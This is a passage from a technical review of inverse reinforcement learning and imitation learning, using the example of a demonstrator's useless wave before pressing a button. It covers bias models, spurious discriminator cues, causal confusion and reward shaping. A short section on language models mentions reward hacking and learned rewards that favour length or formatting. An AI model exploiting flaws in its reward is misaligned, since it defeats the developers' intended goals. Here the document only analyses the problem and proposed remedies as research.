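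Christiano says that researchers already solve the problem in narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, and pressing a button would surely count too. He doubts that the approach extends to designing a city or running a company, but he doesn't claim to prove that it can't. He also suspects that we may eventually learn from cognitive science that the question wasn't well defined. A wave might be part greeting and part nerves, and there may be no fact about how much of it the demonstrator wants.

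### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

The most direct reply is to assume more about how people go wrong. If a learner is given the form of a bias, it can work backwards from the behaviour to the reward. In another example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, but an optimist risks the hole to head for the larger one, so the optimist's behaviour shows which reward is larger.

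Steinhardt and Evans give an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The tedium of writing it lowers her utility by 1, and the paper earns her an unknown reward, which shrinks slightly each day. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, so each day of waiting suggests that Alice doesn't care about it. Under a model that allows only random error, six days of waiting make it very probable that the reward is worth less to her than the tedium. She then finishes the paper on the last possible day. The model treats the whole episode as random error, and its estimate of the reward ends up little higher than it was before any observations. A second model, which allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate tedium, never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

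The second model does better because Steinhardt and Evans specified which bias to look for, but assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged the time, but a model that attributes the delay to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys the late nights. A machine trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

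Accurate predictions do little to rule out errors like this. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal but slightly wrong details could easily be less accurate. The same could happen with a demonstrator who waves before every task. A model in which the demonstrator enjoys waving predicts each wave, while a model in which waving is a habit has to get the habit's timing right to predict equally well.

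### Learning how a person plans

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data instead. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out doing this with no assumptions, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also gave the machine the rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards but had it start from the assumption that the person was close to optimal.

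The researchers simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares. In each grid, seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones. Half of the twelve also chose their moves with some randomness. In the version with known rewards, a neural network learned from 7,000 tasks to plan like the demonstrator, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it planned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The first three methods all used the same kind of neural network.

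| Demonstrator | Network assumes an optimal person | Network assumes a Boltzmann person | Network learns from tasks with known rewards | Exact planning, with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Gives in to temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |

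Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, learning the planner beat both standard assumptions by a wide margin. Shah and colleagues still judged the result mixed, because a neural network plans only approximately, and this hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. They are mostly right about the noiseless demonstrators, but exact planning often failed badly for the noisy ones.

When the researchers removed the starting assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal and supplied no known rewards, the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this variant was the best at predicting behaviour. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in new grids with different walls, against 62.0% for the version trained on known rewards. The variant that best predicted the demonstrator's actions was therefore almost useless for identifying its goals, as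 Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect.

Known rewards would help with the waving demonstrator. If the demonstrator waves before ten tasks in which waving certainly has no value, a planner learned from those tasks will include the wave, and the reward inferred for an eleventh task won't need to account for it. But someone has to verify that waving has no value in the first ten tasks. The eleventh task also has to be similar to them, which Shah and colleagues admit is a strong assumption, because people have different biases in different kinds of task. If the button in the eleventh task is opposite a colleague's window, for example, the wave may be a greeting.

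The experiment used only simulated demonstrators and didn't include such gestures. It assigned rewards to squares on the grid, so a movement that didn't lead to another square could not have earned one.

### Movements that rest on a false belief

A demonstrator may make a useless movement, such as waving before pressing the button, because they mistakenly think it is needed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such people as acting almost optimally given their beliefs about how the world works. Their method first uses demonstrations of tasks with known rewards to estimate beliefs about cause and effect that would explain the person's actions. It then uses these beliefs to infer the person's reward in new tasks.

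In the button example, the demonstrator believes that a press without a wave does nothing. The demonstrator therefore values waving first at 0.9 and pressing first at only 0.81, because pressing first would waste a step. Given this belief, the true reward, 1 for a press that works and nothing for waving, fully explains the wave. A learner that plans with this reward and the real behaviour of the button will press at once, so here IRL avoids copying the useless wave, as its advocates claim.

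The method needs several tasks with known rewards. With only one task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything the person does. Reddy and colleagues prevent this by requiring one set of beliefs to fit a variety of tasks. They can also assume that the person's only mistakes are to expect one available action to have the effect of another.

In a simulated grid world, the demonstrator had badly wrong beliefs about where each action led. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumed correct beliefs, failed to learn the reward. The same algorithm recovered the reward accurately when it was given the demonstrator's beliefs, learned in an earlier stage. A method that tried to infer beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than random but much worse than this two-stage method, and Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

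They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and according to the method, their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. A program then replaced each player's input with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, the players' success rate rose significantly and they crashed less. This is good evidence that real people's mistakes can come from false beliefs that a machine can estimate. It is weaker evidence that the method can infer people's goals, because the study with people measured how well the assistance worked, and only the simulation tested whether the method recovers an unknown reward.

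Correcting a demonstrator's belief is also risky, because the demonstrator may be right. If the button has a motion sensor that the engineer doesn't know about, the "corrected" learner will press it without waving and nothing will happen.

### Movements that respond to something unrecorded

Experts often know things that the data don't record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. Conventional IRL would infer that B is better and that the choices of A were mistakes.

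Hard optimisation would then give B to everyone, treating the choices of A as random slips, and would harm a quarter of the patients. Likewise, a demonstrator who waves in 10% of episodes may be waving a colleague away from the machine. If the records don't show the colleague, the wave looks exactly like a slip.

Benac and colleagues don't try to recover the missing information. They estimate how much of it there would have to be if the experts were in fact acting almost optimally. Their method has two stages:

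1. Ordinary IRL fits one reward to all the recorded behaviour.
2. The method freezes that reward and adds a separate adjustment for each episode, keeping the adjustments as small as it can while making the expert's actions look nearly optimal.

The total size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing. Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation, where the expert knew which way to turn and the learner saw only positions. They also tested it on a cancer-treatment simulator and on real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Accuracy is the percentage of the expert's actions that the fitted model matched. For navigation, it covers only the places where the hidden information mattered.

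| Data | Accuracy with ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two independent hidden choices | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator, one weak feature hidden | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator, only time visible | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
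| Intensive care, only time visible | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because the method fits each adjustment to the same actions it has to explain, and a large enough adjustment could account for any sequence of actions. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. They grew when the researchers hid more useful information, and in the intensive-care data they hardly changed when the researchers restored features that predicted treatment poorly.

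None of this shows that the intensive-care doctors were right. The method assumes that they were nearly optimal, so if a doctor preferred one drug for some patients out of habit, the method would attribute that preference to missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors, and they trust the doctors.

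### Infants and the head touch

A learner can also misinterpret a movement if it is mistaken about what the demonstrator could do. Steinhardt and Evans warn that if a model wrongly assumes a person could have taken an action, it may infer that the person strongly prefers to avoid it.

Developmental psychologists have studied a version of this problem with infants. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light-box by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free for one group, while for the other she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants played with the box a week later, nine of the 13 who had seen free hands (69%) used their heads, compared with three of the 14 who had seen the blanket (21%). The sample was small, but the difference was statistically significant. Every infant in both groups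 also touched the box by hand.

Gergely explains such results by a "principle of rational action", which infants use to relate an action to its goal and to the constraints of the situation. If an adult uses her head when her hands are free, her choice suggests that using the head has some advantage. An adult holding a blanket has no better option, so an infant whose own hands are free can use them instead of copying her.

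The Boltzmann model gives the same inference. Suppose a learner with β = 1 starts with a 50% probability that touching with the head is worth 2 more than touching by hand, and a 50% probability that it is worth 2 less. If the hands are free, seeing the adult use the head raises the first probability to 88%. If the blanket leaves the head as the only option, the adult would use it either way, so the probability stays at 50%. A learner that doesn't account for the blanket would still move to 88%, because it treats the hands as free.

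Researchers dispute whether infants reason like this. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) propose in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants* that the blanket distracted them. According to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation, the researchers let infants get used to the blanket for five minutes before the demonstration. About 70% then copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied. Seeing the blanket for longer should, if anything, have made it easier for the infants to understand why she used her head.

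Even if the original explanation is correct, it is an awkward model for a learner that is supposed to drop useless movements. Touching the light-box with the head had no advantage over using a hand. On that explanation, infants who saw that the adult's hands were free copied the head touch more often because they assumed the adult had a reason for it.

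## Neural-network rewards that pick up incidental features

The infants in the light-box studies could tell the adult's action from the room around her, but a neural network that learns a reward from camera images starts without that ability.

With hand-made features, an engineer decides what the reward can depend on. For example, no reward in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment could favour lane changes, because no feature counted them. A neural network trained on images instead builds its own features from the pixels and uses whichever ones help it fit the data. These may include spurious features, which accompany expert behaviour in the data but have no bearing on the task, such as the demonstrator's wave, the colour of the wall or a flaw in the camera.

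### One round of adversarial training

Most of the evidence concerns adversarial methods such as GAIL, which use a discriminator to make the learner match the expert's occupancy measure. Suppose a camera films a robot arm while a person steers it by remote control to wave and then press a button. A round of training has four steps.

1. The learner moves the arm for a few episodes, and a camera films those too.
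2. The discriminator receives equal numbers of frames from the demonstrations and from the learner's episodes. Training adjusts it until its output, D, is close to 1 for expert frames and close to 0 for learner frames.
3. Each of the learner's frames earns a reward of −log(1 − D), so a frame earns more if the discriminator classes it as the expert's.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to collect more of this reward, and the next round begins.

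Step 3 uses the same formula as *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019). None of the steps refers to the button. Any difference between the two sets of frames helps the discriminator, whether or not it concerns the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes IRL algorithms in general as repeatedly picking a reward that discriminates between learner and expert.

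If a perfect discriminator uses only one cue, its output D for a frame with that cue is the fraction of expert frames that have the cue, divided by the sum of the fractions of expert and learner frames that have it. The invented figures below show how the reward changes.

| What the frame shows | Share of expert frames | Share of learner frames | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed, early in training | 10% | 1% | 0.91 | 2.40 |
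| Button pressed, once the learner presses as often | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Wave, while the learner rarely waves | 9% | 1% | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Wave, once the learner waves as often | 9% | 9% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White wall, found only behind the learner | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A cue that doesn't separate the two sets earns 0.69. Early in training, pressing and waving both earn much more than that. Once the learner presses as often as the expert, pressing loses its advantage, and a learner that still rarely waves gains more by waving. The bonus for waving disappears only when the learner waves as often as the expert.

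If the reward depends on wall colour, and the wall is grey in every demonstration but white in every learner frame, the learner gets no reward whatever it does with the arm. It can't change the wall's colour, so the reward gives it no guidance about pressing the button or waving.

A camera artefact can lead the learner to make a useless movement that the demonstrator never made. Suppose an old camera left every expert frame slightly blurred, while the learner's newer camera blurs a frame only when the arm moves fast. If the learned reward depends on blur, the learner can earn reward by shaking the arm.

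Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, compare the problem to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the scenery behind them. A camera operator who used that classifier's signal to choose what to film might end up pointing the camera away from the animals.

### Extra blocks on the table

Żołna and colleagues showed that spurious cues ruin rewards in practice, at least in simulation. They collected 100 demonstrations of each task, such as lifting a red block, from people steering simulated robot arms. The discriminator took single observations as input, without the expert's actions. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and a learner scored a point for each step in which the task was solved. The researchers used this score only for testing.

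In one test, adding a blue block and a green block that were irrelevant to the task lowered the score of an improved version of GAIL from about 165 to about 30. Its discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration without using the arm's movements.

Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers started the learner's episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the expert, and the same version of GAIL did much better. The researchers also recorded 25 new demonstrations by a human expert. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the original demonstrations but stayed below 0.5 for the new ones, so it misclassified them as the learner's.

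A learner can also make progress with a reward that carries no information about the task. The researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every learner frame. On plain lifting, learners trained with this rule still reached about half the score of the researchers' best method, probably because the training data included the demonstrations, with a reward of 1 for each frame. With the extra blocks, their average score fell below 5.

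Their remedy, task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), adds a set of expert and learner frames that the discriminator must fail to tell apart, because they should differ only in irrelevant ways. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, its training objective on them reverses, and it unlearns the cue it was using. The researchers filled the set with the first 10 frames of each episode, before much task behaviour had occurred.

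Both TRAIL and the improved GAIL also ended an episode early once the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for 10 steps. A learner that has already succeeded produces frames that look like the expert's, so the discriminator has only spurious cues to tell them apart. Both methods normally distorted the images at random, such as by cropping, rotating or brightening them. The table gives the approximate best scores from the first 12 hours of training.

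| Method | Lifting | Lifting with two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Improved GAIL | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| Improved GAIL, no image distortion | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL, no image distortion | 165 | 10 |

TRAIL solved the problem that GAIL failed to solve, and it also worked when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the learner's. But it failed with the extra blocks when the researchers left out the random distortion, so the second set of frames wasn't enough by itself.

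None of these tests involved a useless movement, but TRAIL's design suggests that whether one earned reward would depend on when it occurred. One of the simulated arms ran at 10 steps per second, so its first 10 frames covered one second. If the demonstrator waves during that second, the wave falls among the frames that the discriminator must ignore, so it should stop earning reward. A wave in the third second would still count as expert behaviour.

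Żołna and colleagues also tried filling the set with frames from a random policy, run once in the expert's surroundings and once in the learner's. The two versions performed similarly in their test. But because a random policy doesn't reproduce the demonstrator's wave, this version would remove a difference in wall colour from the reward and leave the wave in it. They point out that TRAIL helps whenever the designer has some prior knowledge of what is irrelevant. Behaviour alone couldn't have supplied that knowledge, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

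### How cloning gets confused instead

Behavioural cloning scored about the same with the extra blocks as without them, although it scored lower than TRAIL. Cloning never compares the expert with the learner, so it cannot exploit a difference between their surroundings.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a brake indicator on its dashboard. The indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, so a cloned policy can predict the recorded braking very well by checking the light. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, and the policy is waiting for the light. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

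In tests on a simple car-control task, a hopping robot and three Atari games, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the policy could see. The cloned policies still predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. But when they acted for themselves, they earned less reward than policies without the extra information, or needed many more demonstrations to match them.

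The same pattern appears in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's behavior better than one that didn't, but it averaged more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4) and needed more interventions (2.9 versus 1.3).

GAIL seems less prone to this mistake. On the hopping robot, its training curves did not differ significantly with and without the previous action in its input. A GAIL learner acts in the environment while it trains. If it waits for the brake light before braking, it never brakes, so its behavior soon differs from the expert's and it earns little reward until it finds a better cue. But the evidence is thin and comes from one robot. GAIL also needed about 1,500 episodes, compared with tens for de Haan and colleagues' own method, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

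In these results, adversarial IRL and cloning are each misled by a cue that doesn't mislead the other. Being unaffected by either cue doesn't help a method avoid copying the demonstrator's wave. Causal confusion is a mistake about what prompts the expert's actions, so a cloned policy without it would still wave exactly when the demonstrator would.

A confused policy might do worse by never starting to wave, or never stopping. At 10 frames per second a wave lasts several frames, so the best predictor of waving in one frame is waving in the frame before, and the policy might rely on that. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on the previous action the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

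Work from the past year shows that spurious features are still a problem for robots that learn by imitation, and that distracting objects can mislead cloning too. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites research in which ACT, an imitation policy for robots, relied on irrelevant objects. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) studies policies that take in images and written instructions and can come to depend on camera angle, background or lighting. Its method substantially reduced the loss of performance when these changed, but did not eliminate it. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) still uses a version of the 2019 test, in which icons drawn on driving images reveal the expert's action.

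Causal confusion can affect a learned reward as well as a policy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which a network learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of attempts. The confusion persisted even with many comparisons.

### Demonstrators with different habits

Engineers often pool recordings from several people, and one person's habits can then pass for part of being an expert. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, propose keeping the demonstrators apart and looking for a reward that fits each of them. They assume that all the demonstrators perform the task nearly optimally but have additional preferences of their own. In the maximum entropy version, the method adds a penalty for each demonstrator:

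penalty = ‖(that demonstrator's average feature totals) − (the totals the model predicts)‖²

Suppose Ann waves before every press and Ben never waves. If they supply equal numbers of demonstrations, a model fitted to the pooled data predicts a wave in half of the episodes. A feature that detects waves then adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the penalty for each of them. A feature that detects presses adds almost nothing, because both always press. The network can lower the penalty by learning features that respond to the press but not the wave.

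If Ann and Ben both wave every time, the method penalizes the wave feature no more than the press feature, so the penalty doesn't favor dropping it. The method can therefore filter out one person's habit but not a habit that everyone shares, such as one they all learned from the same instructor. It would also penalize a useful safety check that only Ann makes.

Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid, where three groups of simulated experts took different routes between the same two corners. One group supplied most of the demonstrations, though the paper gives the group sizes as 40, 10 and 1 in its text and as 400, 25 and 3 in a caption. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL overfitted to the demonstrated routes, while the penalised version recovered a reward that accounted for the different routes. The comparison is based on pictures of the recovered rewards, and a different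 route to the same corner isn't necessarily a useless movement.

The researchers also learned rewards for simulated walking robots, using demonstrations in which random noise had a 30% chance of disturbing the expert's action at each step. New learners trained on the penalised rewards generally did better after the researchers altered the robots' physics. However, the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that worked best on each robot, which makes the method look better. Random noise also produces occasional slips, and an expert's consistent useless habit would be harder to filter out.

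### The experiment that seems to be missing

A direct test would add a useless wave to an expert's demonstrations, train one learner on them with IRL and another with behavioral cloning, and count how often each waves. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

The closest experiment is a small navigation test by Ovinnikov and Buhmann. An agent moves across a plane towards a target, and the true reward depends only on its distance from the target. To simulate experts from different backgrounds, they added an intermediate goal that varied between experts. A trip to the intermediate goal is presumably a detour for someone who cares only about the target.

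They trained two adversarial methods, GAIL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), on 10 such demonstrations, with and without a penalty like the one for Ann and Ben. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced AIRL. Scores closer to zero are better, and the experts averaged −23,665.

Without the penalty, GAIL scored between −22,320 and −33,013, depending on how many times the researchers updated the discriminator each round. Its best score was slightly higher than the experts', which could mean it dropped some of the detours, but the difference is smaller than the reported spread of the scores.

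The penalty had mixed results in Ovinnikov and Buhmann's experiments, although they describe its effect as consistently positive. Across 32 combinations of method, penalty strength and number of updates, the average score was better with the penalty in 16 and worse in the other 16. The penalty looked more useful on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, although walking forward involves no intermediate goal to copy. On that task, it raised the score of one version of GAIL from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304.

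The navigation scores can't show whether a learner copied the detours, because a learner that moved badly for other reasons would also score low. The detours also varied between experts, which made them easier to drop than a wave that appears in every demonstration.

A better test would record the movement as well as the score, because a wave can lower the score so little that a learner could copy the habit perfectly and still score almost optimally. The test should also vary how often the demonstrator waves, because a learner would respond differently under exact matching than under hard optimisation.

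*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes a similar study with primates, in which a demonstrator used a tool on a puzzle box and some of the actions were irrelevant to getting the reward. The animals copied all of the actions when the box was opaque, but when it was clear, they learned to leave out the irrelevant ones and solved the task more efficiently.

The animals could see through the clear box which actions had an effect. A GAIL learner can discover by trial and error that the button works without a wave, but this doesn't help it earn more reward, because its reward depends on resembling the expert, not on whether the button works.

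### Inspecting a learned reward

If scores can't reveal whether a reward favours the wave, an engineer might examine the reward network directly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried three ways of doing this:

- Gradient maps show which pixels would change the reward most if their values changed slightly.
- Occlusion maps show how much the reward changes when the researcher blurs each part of the image.
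- Counterfactual inputs are images that the researcher edits by hand to test a particular guess.

They trained each network on examples labelled with the true reward, rather than using IRL. This should be much easier than inferring a reward from behaviour, but the networks still learned some strange rules.

In one task, an agent on a grid received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The learned reward closely matched the true one. But the gradient maps suggested that the network used only the image from after the move, not the one from before it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 1 unless a goal block was visible. This rule works in the original task because the agent covers the block when it arrives.

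Tests on edited images confirmed the guess that the network was rewarding the absence of goal blocks. The network output about 1 when the goal block was deleted, even though the agent had reached nothing. It output about 0 when the agent reached the goal block but a second one had been added to the image. If the world contained an object that removes goal blocks, a learner trained on this reward would go to that object.

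In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, because it changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display updates one step later, the network relied on the ball instead. When the researchers hid the display in Seaquest, the learned reward became much noisier. A policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward without the display.

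An engineer could use the same tools to check for a reward for waving, by blurring the waving hand or editing the wave out of a recording and seeing whether the reward drops. But a drop doesn't establish that a learner will wave, since the bonus may be too small to make up for the delay. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that existing techniques give equal weight to every change in the output, whether or not it changes the best policy.

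In GAIL, the discriminator gives extra reward for waving only while the learner waves less often than the demonstrator. An engineer who examines the discriminator after the learner has picked up the habit may find no extra reward for waving, so counting the learner's waves would be more reliable.

### Rewards learned from written answers

Developers also train language models on demonstrations, which are example answers. Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to text. It raises the probability of each word in the example answer, given the question and the words before it, so it trains the model to copy a stock opening phrase just as much as a correct fact.

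IRL-style fine-tuning learns a reward for complete answers from example answers, then trains the model with that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this work and stresses the need to build neural reward models from human data.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents a method of this kind called PARED. It describes each answer by a small set of features and trains a simple discriminator to separate the example answers from the model's own. The resulting reward can be used for reranking, in which the model writes several answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward, or for adversarial training, in which reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The paper reports improvements for models with and without prior supervised fine-tuning.

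The discriminator can rely on the same kind of spurious cue as the one in GAIL. Suppose 60% of the example answers contain a bulleted list, but only 20% of the model's own answers do. If the features capture lists, a list is evidence that an answer came from the examples, so it earns reward whether or not it helps the reader. Length and favourite phrases could earn reward in the same way if the features capture them and the examples differ from the model's answers in these respects.

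Reranking could then exaggerate the habit of using lists. If the reward depended only on lists and each answer had a 20% chance of containing one, a program that chose the best of four answers would return a list 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), about as often as the human writers used one. With 16 answers, it would return a list 97% of the time. Unlike reranking with a fixed reward, adversarial training limits this effect, because a discriminator that keeps learning stops rewarding lists once the model uses them as often as the examples do.

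The mechanism predicts that rewards learned from demonstrations can pick up length, phrasing or format, but experiments that isolate these effects are hard to find. Better answers from the model don't show that the reward ignores such features, because a reward could favour both better content and longer answers.

Unlike a reward network that reads raw text, PARED has few features and an explicit reward, so a developer who finds a large weight on length can remove it. A person then controls the feature list again, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. *IR³* (2026) proposes using IRL itself to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

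A developer who removes format from the reward may also remove something that readers want. Wiliński and colleagues used PARED to train a single model to adapt its answers to different audiences' preferences. Writers may use a bulleted list out of habit in a letter of condolence, but the list may be the most useful part of a repair manual. A discriminator trained on both kinds of document can't separate the lists that the writers would defend from those they wouldn't.

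## What the recovered reward does in a changed environment

A movement can be useful in one environment and useless in another. Suppose a demonstrator steers a robot round a wall to its charging point, and a builder later takes the wall down. The detour was the best route during the demonstration, but it now wastes time.

IRL ought to do well here. The demonstrator made no mistakes, so the method doesn't need a model of human error, and a reward for reaching the charger explains every step of the route. With the wall removed, a learner that has recovered this goal should drive straight across where the wall stood, while a cloned policy would still take the detour.

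While the wall stands, the robot goes round it whether it is rewarded for reaching the charger or for following the route, so nobody can tell the two rewards apart where the demonstrations took place. They lead to different behaviour only once the wall is gone, which makes reuse in a changed environment the clearest test of what a reward contains. If the learner's environment has states that the expert's lacked, Arora and Doshi expect that the reward will probably just need extending to those states, whereas a learned policy might have to be discarded.

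### Rewards that differ only by shaping

Even unlimited demonstrations in one environment leave some doubt about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces the doubt to two sources, which are rewards in states that nobody can reach and potential-based shaping. Shaping adds a term to the reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

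The potential, Φ, gives each state a number, which can be anything except in states where the task ends, where it must be 0. The learner gains γΦ(s′) for entering a state and loses Φ(s′) for leaving it one step later, and after discounting these two amounts cancel. Over a whole route, only −Φ of the starting state remains, so the total reward of every route from the same start changes by the same amount and the best route stays the best.

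*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits this result to Ng and colleagues in 1999. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the transition probabilities are unknown.

### After the wall has gone

One example is a map with four squares: A, B, C and the goal. A wall stands between A and the goal, so the demonstrator goes from A through B and C to the goal. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best route is worth 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. Using these values as the potential gives the following shaped reward.

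| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.81 − 0.81 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 | 0 |
| C to goal | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 |
| A into the wall, staying at A | 0 | 0.729 − 0.81 | −0.081 |

Every step of the demonstrated route earns 0, and pushing against the wall carries a penalty of 0.081, the value lost by wasting a step at A. As long as the wall stands, this reward makes only the right route optimal.

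Many IRL methods store one number for each state and action. The number for going straight ahead from A is −0.081. When the builder removes the wall, this action leads to the goal, but the stored number doesn't change.

| Reward the learner uses | Value of the detour | Value of going straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.81 | 1 |
| Shaped reward, stored by state and action | 0 | −0.081 |
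| Shaped reward, recalculated from the states before and after each move | 0 | 0.19 |

A learner that has inferred the stored reward and maximises it perfectly still takes the detour, as a behavioural clone would. With a reward for reaching the goal, it would go straight across.

The last row shows that shaping by itself does no harm. Ng and colleagues' result holds in any environment, provided the shaping term depends on the states the robot actually leaves and enters. But the demonstrations contain no move from A to the goal, and a learner can't calculate the reward for that move without knowing the formula. If it had only stored a number for each state, action and next state, it would have to guess. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, for a wide class of models of the demonstrator, a reward inferred from behaviour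 in one environment isn't guaranteed to give the right optimal policies when the transition probabilities change.

A shaped reward can also make a learner keep waving after the wave has become useless. Suppose the button has a motion sensor and ignores any press that doesn't follow a wave. The demonstrator then needs to wave, and a shaped reward can assign 0 to waving first, 0 to pressing afterwards and −0.09 to pressing too soon. If an engineer removes the sensor, a learner that keeps this reward will still wave first, although that is worth 0.9 and pressing immediately would now be worth 1.

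### Separating the reward from the environment

One way to avoid this is to keep actions out of the reward. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) with this in mind. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, but the discriminator has a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and f is a function that training adjusts. Once the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Fu and colleagues show that this is the expert's advantage function, the kind of reward that kept the detour in the wall example. They therefore split f into two parts:

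f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, depends only on the state, while the second, h, absorbs the shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g provably equals the true reward plus a constant.

The proof also requires the environment to satisfy a condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in a single step. Links also chain, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. A reward that ignores actions can include shaping only if all the states reachable in one step from a given state have the same potential. In a decomposable environment, this means every state has the same potential, so the shaping only adds a constant.

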